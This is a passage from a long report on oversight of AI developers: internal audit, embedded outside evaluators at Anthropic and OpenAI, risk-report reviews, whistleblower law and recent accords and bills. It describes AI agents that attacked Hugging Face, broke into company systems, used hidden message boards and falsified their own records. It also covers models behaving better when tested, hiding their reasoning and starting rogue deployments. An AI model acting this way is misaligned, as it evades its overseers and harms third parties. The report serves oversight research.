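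For staffing, they favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can work with secret material on the company's secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but sensitive data may have to leave the company, and the firm may also want to sell consulting to the developer. The mix can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

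The biggest difference from ordinary auditing is how often audits are needed. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that major model releases come roughly every 110 days and that training compute doubles about every six months, so a developer could release three major models and quadruple its training compute between annual audits. They propose annual audits for governance, automated checks for system controls, and extra reviews after an incident. Rapid reviews would still take six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases.

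The design departs most from the profession's rule that internal auditors should see everything. A stolen copy of a model's weights could do great harm, and every extra person with access adds some risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest graded access, secure rooms and time-limited sessions. Auditors who still can't see the technical evidence should say that they can give only limited assurance. Managers could cite security to withhold an embarrassing record, so someone outside management should settle disputes over access. The audit committee is the obvious choice, if at least one member understands the reason for the refusal.

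### Whether anyone has created one

No developer seems to have an internal audit team of the kind Schuett describes. He found no sign of one in public information, though a company may not advertise such a team. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover governance and compliance with safety frameworks.

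Some AI developers have arrangements close to the internal audit function Schuett describes. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have ordinary internal audit departments, as large listed companies usually do, but these developed around accounts and general business risks. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for ways its safety methods could fail, and has reviewed one of the company's own risk reports. The team has the technical skill that Schuett worries internal auditors may lack. But it is a research team, and the internal auditor he describes would report to the board and also check whether the company keeps its commitments.

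OpenAI promised California that its company board would have an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The New York Stock Exchange requires every company it lists to have an internal audit function that assesses risk management, usually within a year of listing, but Nasdaq has no such rule. Even if OpenAI listed on the New York exchange, its internal auditors would probably start with the accounts, and they would examine the tests for dangerous capabilities only if the directors included them in the audit plan.

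## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees both need technical people who can examine a company's models without working for it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space, laptops and access to its internal tools to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Outsiders who assess a developer's models or safety practices from the inside are called embedded evaluators.

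METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Unlike a resident bank examiner, it has no regulator behind it that can demand records and issue orders.

### From testing a model to examining a company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, was one of the first testers. It never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released and could not train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might miss, so it could say fairly little about the final product.

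In this kind of test, evaluators send a model questions or tasks and study how it responds. The result doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, but the model may recognize the test and behave better than usual. In its review of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed.

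Outside tests also cover only part of the risk, because they don't show how a developer's staff use a model before its release or whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argued in May that without deeper access, outsiders and governments might soon find it hard to check developers' claims about keeping control of their models.

An evaluator inside the company can read the training records, the company's own test results and the logs of what the model did when staff used it. She can also ask the engineer who ran a test why he left out a result. This should make her less likely than an outside tester to miss a danger or exaggerate one. If a model fails a hacking test, for example, its written reasoning may show whether it lacked the skill or held back.

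### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

One arrangement, partway between outside testing and working inside the company, was for the evaluator to review the company's own argument that its models were safe. In 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging the company or others in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. It gave METR the full text and asked for a public review. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that October.

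METR sent Anthropic a checklist of facts that had to be true for the argument to work. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff had not noticed this until METR asked, and an outside tester would probably not have discovered it.

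METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. That interview provides some evidence, but one volunteer is a very small sample, and people who volunteer may not be the ones with doubts.

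The review handled secrecy rather well, because readers who could not see the redacted passages had the judgment of an outside evaluator who had seen them. Anthropic showed METR both the full report and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. METR judged them small and justified, and recommended that Anthropic summarize one set of withheld facts about how much more powerful the newer models were. Anthropic then added more detail.

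An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk was low, but readers could not tell from the corrected report how good Anthropic's argument had been before the review.

METR dealt with this in its later reviews by publishing two versions, one assessing the report as first received and one accounting for the company's expected corrections. Publishing both made a difference in May 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher.

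When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether its model met the threshold, the lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 percent. Five at first chose something higher, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify their answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

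METR (2026) found that the evidence in the report did not support Anthropic's conclusion, but it still judged the conclusion correct. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a whole field of research. A company is unlikely to make this kind of finding about itself, because its staff already believe the conclusion and have little reason to check the argument.

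METR disclosed in an appendix that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the May review, which it did not use. METR hoped to limit such rights to redactions in future. The veto posed less risk because Anthropic also let METR tell people that a review was under way, so somebody would have asked why if none had appeared.

The review was also slow. METR began on March 6, sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and published on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

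### Four companies in one report

For a wider evaluation in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

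METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response. This was a clear improvement on earlier contracts, some of which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

METR also listed weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have left the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it left before approving the use of its information. The companies could redact or anonymize private details, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided drawing attention to differences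 between the companies.

The most serious weakness is probably that a developer can withdraw without the public knowing. A developer has the strongest reason to withdraw when the evaluators find something damaging, and if it does, the public reads a report on the remaining companies and never learns that another took part. Nobody outside METR can rule out that this happened here, although the report includes all the largest American developers one would expect except xAI.

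METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. This is a mild form of capture, which overseers rarely admit to in print. METR takes no fee that a company could withdraw, but a company can stop inviting it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the same arrangement, because OpenAI had a lot to lose from the findings. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate what its agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning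 and collaboration* (2026).

The day before the agreement, METR had published its own proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI accepted six questions close to those in the proposal, mostly about what the agents did and why, and added one about whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI left out questions about whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training and how to correct it. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

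OpenAI also set the period the review covered, June 26 to July 13. The agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after July 13. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that this later break-in was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. METR's team did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

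The team could study the records only in OpenAI's offices and had planned to spend two days there. At first it had about 80 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what individual agents did and thought. During the visit OpenAI supplied about 200 more and, late on the last day, a full copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the records were.

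OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6, and this time the researchers checked whether the records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the agents behind only three of those. When OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

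This can happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, so the first set left out agents that had helped in less obvious ways. If the team had accepted that set, it would have unknowingly described the incident from less than a third of the evidence.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search and shared almost 1,200 transcripts for a third visit, on August 15 and 16. The team could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and it estimated that the transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity. The team did not discover until this visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

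The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI in several ways. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors a careful person would not have made and often accepted the rogue agents' view of events. It could not rule out that the model had sometimes lied.

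The report came out on August 26. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text mentioned it.

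METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. It wrote in a footnote that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

This restraint may be reasonable while developers can refuse access, but it would be a fault if access were compulsory. In an invented example, ten incidents each produce ten important findings. A tactful evaluator is invited to eight of the incidents and publishes 7 in 10 findings, for a total of 56. A blunt evaluator publishes everything but is invited to only two, for a total of 20. If a law gave evaluators access to every incident, the blunt one would publish all 100 findings and the tactful one 70.

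That same summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since patched in its production safeguards. They worked under tighter rules than the Hugging Face team. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

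### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, a voluntary accord at the White House committed the largest developers to some form of independent evaluation.

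As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish under their contracts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic had softened its position in some of these talks. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said that it only redacted confidential information.

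On October 14, METR called on developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and to disclose what they had withheld or redacted. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI followed on November 16.

### What each evaluator can see and publish

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, with METR alone in the highest and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the tiers, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives more of the company's reasoning. OpenAI made a separate agreement with each of its four "embedded assessors", which are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

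| Term | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's two lower tiers | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Staff | Employees may talk to it as they would to a colleague | Depends on the task | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Depends on the task |
| Systems and records | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk teams | Lowest tier: what a narrow task needs. Middle tier: more information | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | METR: one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's tests of model behavior. Goodfire: the inner workings of models |
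| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Matters outside the agreed task | Internal chat; anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or trade-secret reasons | Internal chat; matters outside the agreed task |
| Who approves publication | METR decides | Lowest tier: Anthropic. Middle tier: the evaluator | Apollo decides, but OpenAI can redact | Transluce cannot publish results on unreleased models; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
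| Disputing redactions | METR can say publicly whether they are justified | Middle tier: yes | Apollo can explain how they weaken its evidence | OpenAI's general practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions |

METR has better terms at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI. It can investigate the company's risks, incidents and practices, whereas each of OpenAI's assessors answers an agreed question. Anthropic can remove passages from METR's reports if they fall into a few categories fixed in advance. METR can object publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information, but it can't reverse the decision.

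The ban on information about model architecture, the design of the model's internal parts, could matter more than it seems to. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the model did an unusually large amount of computing between one visible word and the next, because such a model might reason without writing its reasoning down. The answer depends partly on architecture, so although Anthropic may well be willing to answer such questions in general terms, METR may not be able to check the answers.

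Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold evidence or demand a redaction merely because a finding makes it look bad. But it can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, which could leave readers little means of judging Apollo's opinion.

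Apollo also works under an unusual rule about what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that her team skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having unconfirmed remarks published, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

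The rule about whom Apollo can talk to is harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved comes to the evaluators, they have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio. An employee who knew this would be less likely to report a problem. Employees at OpenAI may be especially careful because the company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, and two of them blamed their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that explanation.

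### The companies' reasons

Both developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. An evaluator who sees how OpenAI trains its models in November may be at Anthropic in January. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure has a drawback, because an evaluator who has seen several companies can more easily spot a weak practice at one of them. An audit partner who has a dozen parts makers as clients has the same advantage.

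Anthropic also argues that it can't publish everything and let the public judge, because some details of its safety work would help people misuse its models. It prefers to show the details to a few experts who can publish reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is sensible if readers have good reason to trust the experts, which depends on how much the company lets them disclose.

The security worry is legitimate, because attackers target evaluators too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer reduces this risk by letting evaluators use its laptops and offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

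OpenAI's other defence is that nobody has settled how embedded evaluation should work. The company told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff beyond those it had already approved. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagrees that AI is a special case. She told The New York Times that assessors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property.

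### What critics of the terms object to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the company's internal chat. The company has some reason to withhold chat logs, which are full of private and irrelevant remarks. But they are also one of the few records not prepared for an audience, and they show what engineers tell one another before anyone writes a summary for management.

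OpenAI acknowledged that its first assessment with METR was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehavior by OpenAI's models, but the assessment covers only one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still waiting for agreement on its scope.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an auditor would usually check first. Transluce comes closest, since it will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests and may later look at how the results affect decisions to release a model. Thezvi also notes that the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. That seems right, since the evaluators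 can talk only to approved staff about one project and cannot read the company's chat.

Some evaluators also have other business with the companies they assess. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models. Accenture also sells its clients services built on those models, under a partnership that it and Anthropic announced in December 2025. A bad report on the models could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as a contract. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict as Enron's auditor. Nobody has shown that the conflict has affected Faculty's work.

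According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence. But Goodfire's main job at OpenAI is to help researchers find and fix problems in training, which makes it closer to a consultant than an overseer, so its presence shouldn't count as an audit.

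### Who pays the evaluators

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, but it does accept free use of the company's models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, this access was worth about $400,000. METR could use it only for the inquiry, so it gave METR little reason to please OpenAI.

METR can afford this policy because it has other funders. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Few evaluators could raise that much, and if developers start to use many more of them, most will need someone to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

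Paying evaluators from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the pressure created by fees. But METR's footnotes suggest that an evaluator with no fee to lose can still be cautious for fear of losing access. A fund would not help with that unless developers also gave up the choice of evaluator.

Choosing evaluators by lottery, as in Gujarat, would be difficult today because so few organizations can do the work. A developer could still agree to accept any evaluator from a list that someone else drew up. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators negotiate with the companies they assess and no common rules protect them.

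### Levels of access and assurance

Evaluators who negotiate separately have little leverage, because a developer can choose whichever one asks for the least. A shared minimum standard would help, since an evaluator could then refuse a bad contract without expecting a competitor to accept it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has written one called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness about the terms of its work. The standard is voluntary, so it will help only if evaluators are willing to turn down work.

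Other proposals try to help the public tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its first framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest level is a time-limited audit in which the auditors take much of the company's information on trust. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

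A level of this kind would help readers who can't assess the evidence themselves. The Hugging Face inquiry lasted six days and relied on records that OpenAI supplied, so it would rank low on such a scale, however good the researchers were. METR's arrangement at Anthropic would rank higher because METR's staff can look for records themselves, though the arrangement still relies on the company's goodwill. The scale would do some harm if companies advertised the lowest level as proof of safety.

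Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word. Researchers have proposed three levels of access to fill the gap. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and get very little information about it. At the middle level, they get some access to what happens inside the model and substantial information about how the company built it. At the highest, they can examine and modify the model and receive comprehensive information. Time also matters, because a week with full access may achieve less than two months with partial access.

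METR's position inside Anthropic does not fit neatly on this scale, because METR has wide access to people and records but no right to details of the architecture. A scale of access to the model leaves out much of what an evaluator gains by working inside the company, such as hearing from an employee that a survey had a missing answer. The two scales are probably more useful together, one for how well the evaluator can examine the model and the other for how far she has to trust the company.

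### The first reports

It is too early to judge the new arrangements by their results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on October 20 and November 5, and describes both as external reviews. The first came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so METR probably did most of it the older way, in which the company sends a report and METR responds. NPR reported in November that a recent outside report about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development had worried people in the field. If that was the November review, an evaluator has already told the public something new about a developer's inner workings.

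SecureBio has published a trial review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in this review. Anthropic could reduce the problem by setting the conditions for more access and freedom in advance and basing them on SecureBio's skill and its care with secrets.

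OpenAI's assessors will take longer. Even if both started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks for its first assessment would run until the last days of December, and Apollo's four months until the middle of March 2027. Apollo intends to list the questions it could not assess as well as those it could. Like KPMG's list of what Wirecard had withheld, this would show how much OpenAI's limits on access to staff, chat and records had hindered the evaluators.

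## Protection of staff and compulsory audits at AI developers

Even evaluators who work inside an AI developer learn a lot from its staff. Employees know when a report omits a test, but many will mention it only if they expect to keep their jobs, and until recently the law gave them little protection. In most places, developers can also still decide whether anyone audits them, and legislators are debating how far to change that.

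### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

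That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked developers to stop applying these agreements to concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection, because many of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law.

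### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood team that examined it. The blogger thezvi points out that all three had recently raised alarms in public. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

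The researchers think OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives their accounts. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

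OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three had sent OpenAI a letter asking it to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and make clear how employees may work with outside safety groups. In the memo, the research leader strongly endorsed these requests.

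Both accounts suggest that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the reason for the dismissals. They differ on whether that contact broke a rule, and on whether breaking the rule was the real reason.

Outsiders can't settle either question because they don't know what the researchers shared, what the rules said at the time, or how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. METR, which would know what it had received, declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little, as thezvi accepts, but it would also say little if it had no good explanation.

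Dismissing only critics is weaker evidence of retaliation if critics are concentrated in jobs where people are more likely to be dismissed anyway. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's staff criticize the company in public. If it dismissed three people for reasons unrelated to their opinions, the chance that all three were critics would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But staff who deal with outside evaluators every week have far more opportunities to mishandle information than staff who never meet them, and are probably also more likely to be critics. If all three held such jobs, and half the people in those jobs are critics, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

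OpenAI's history still gives some reason for suspicion. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

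A better process would have let outsiders judge the October dismissals without seeing any secrets. OpenAI could have given each researcher a written charge that named the rule and the incident, and time to reply before anyone decided. Its safety committee, or a lawyer chosen by the committee, could have read the messages, asked METR what it had received, and compared the case with others under the same rule. The committee could then have published its conclusion without the details. Maurene Comey, the federal prosecutor, won her case because she had a legal right to notice and a chance to reply.

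OpenAI could also have published a clear rule in advance. If Korbak's job was to answer METR's questions, he needed to know which answers could get him fired.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier developers even when the activity they report is legal. It covers staff whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A company may not punish these employees for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50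 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

An employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. Merely stating that she mishandled information would not meet that standard.

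Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share these with that person, though the law doesn't forbid it.

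This channel would have fixed part of what went wrong at Danske Bank, where lawyers passed on an incomplete list of Howard Wilkinson's allegations, because under SB 53 directors should get the reports themselves. But the company still runs the channel. The accused officer's deputy may read a report, and in a team of five its content may reveal who wrote it. Quarterly reporting is also slow when major models come out roughly every 110 days, though a company can tell its directors sooner.

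SB 53 would probably not have protected Balesni's or Korbak's conversations with METR, because a private evaluator is not on the list of people an employee may tell. It also does not protect warnings to the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give. An engineer outside the safety teams, or a contractor, may have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. California could fix the first problem fairly easily by adding to the list any evaluator the company itself has admitted.

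### Reporting in Europe and the federal bills

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 for insiders to report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still receive replies. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to the authorities. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go to the press. If an employer dismisses someone who has reported a breach, the employer has to prove it had other grounds.

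The directive is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. The protection also depends on each EU country's own laws. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but if she were fired for it, she probably couldn't use the directive to get her job back.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act, sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights, according to the bill summary in congress.wiki's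 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Under such a law, the exit agreement that OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not have stopped him from making a protected report.

Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it is still pending. A House committee has had the House version since May 2025 but has not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

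The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section against retaliation. When its sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, they left that section out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this odd, because the new bill creates a confidential way for any member of the public to report a serious incident. An employee could use it, but the bill would not protect her job afterwards.

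### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

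This is close to the structure that internal auditors recommend, and closer than anything most of these companies had before. One difference is that the internal team seems to be responsible for both checking the controls and making sure that problems get fixed, which the Institute of Internal Auditors tries to keep separate.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). His description is not quite accurate, because the company being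 audited chooses its auditor.

At a later meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines are useful because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one. But the four commitments do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings or show them to the government, so nobody outside could tell a thorough audit from a token one.

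### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to undergo two different audits (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

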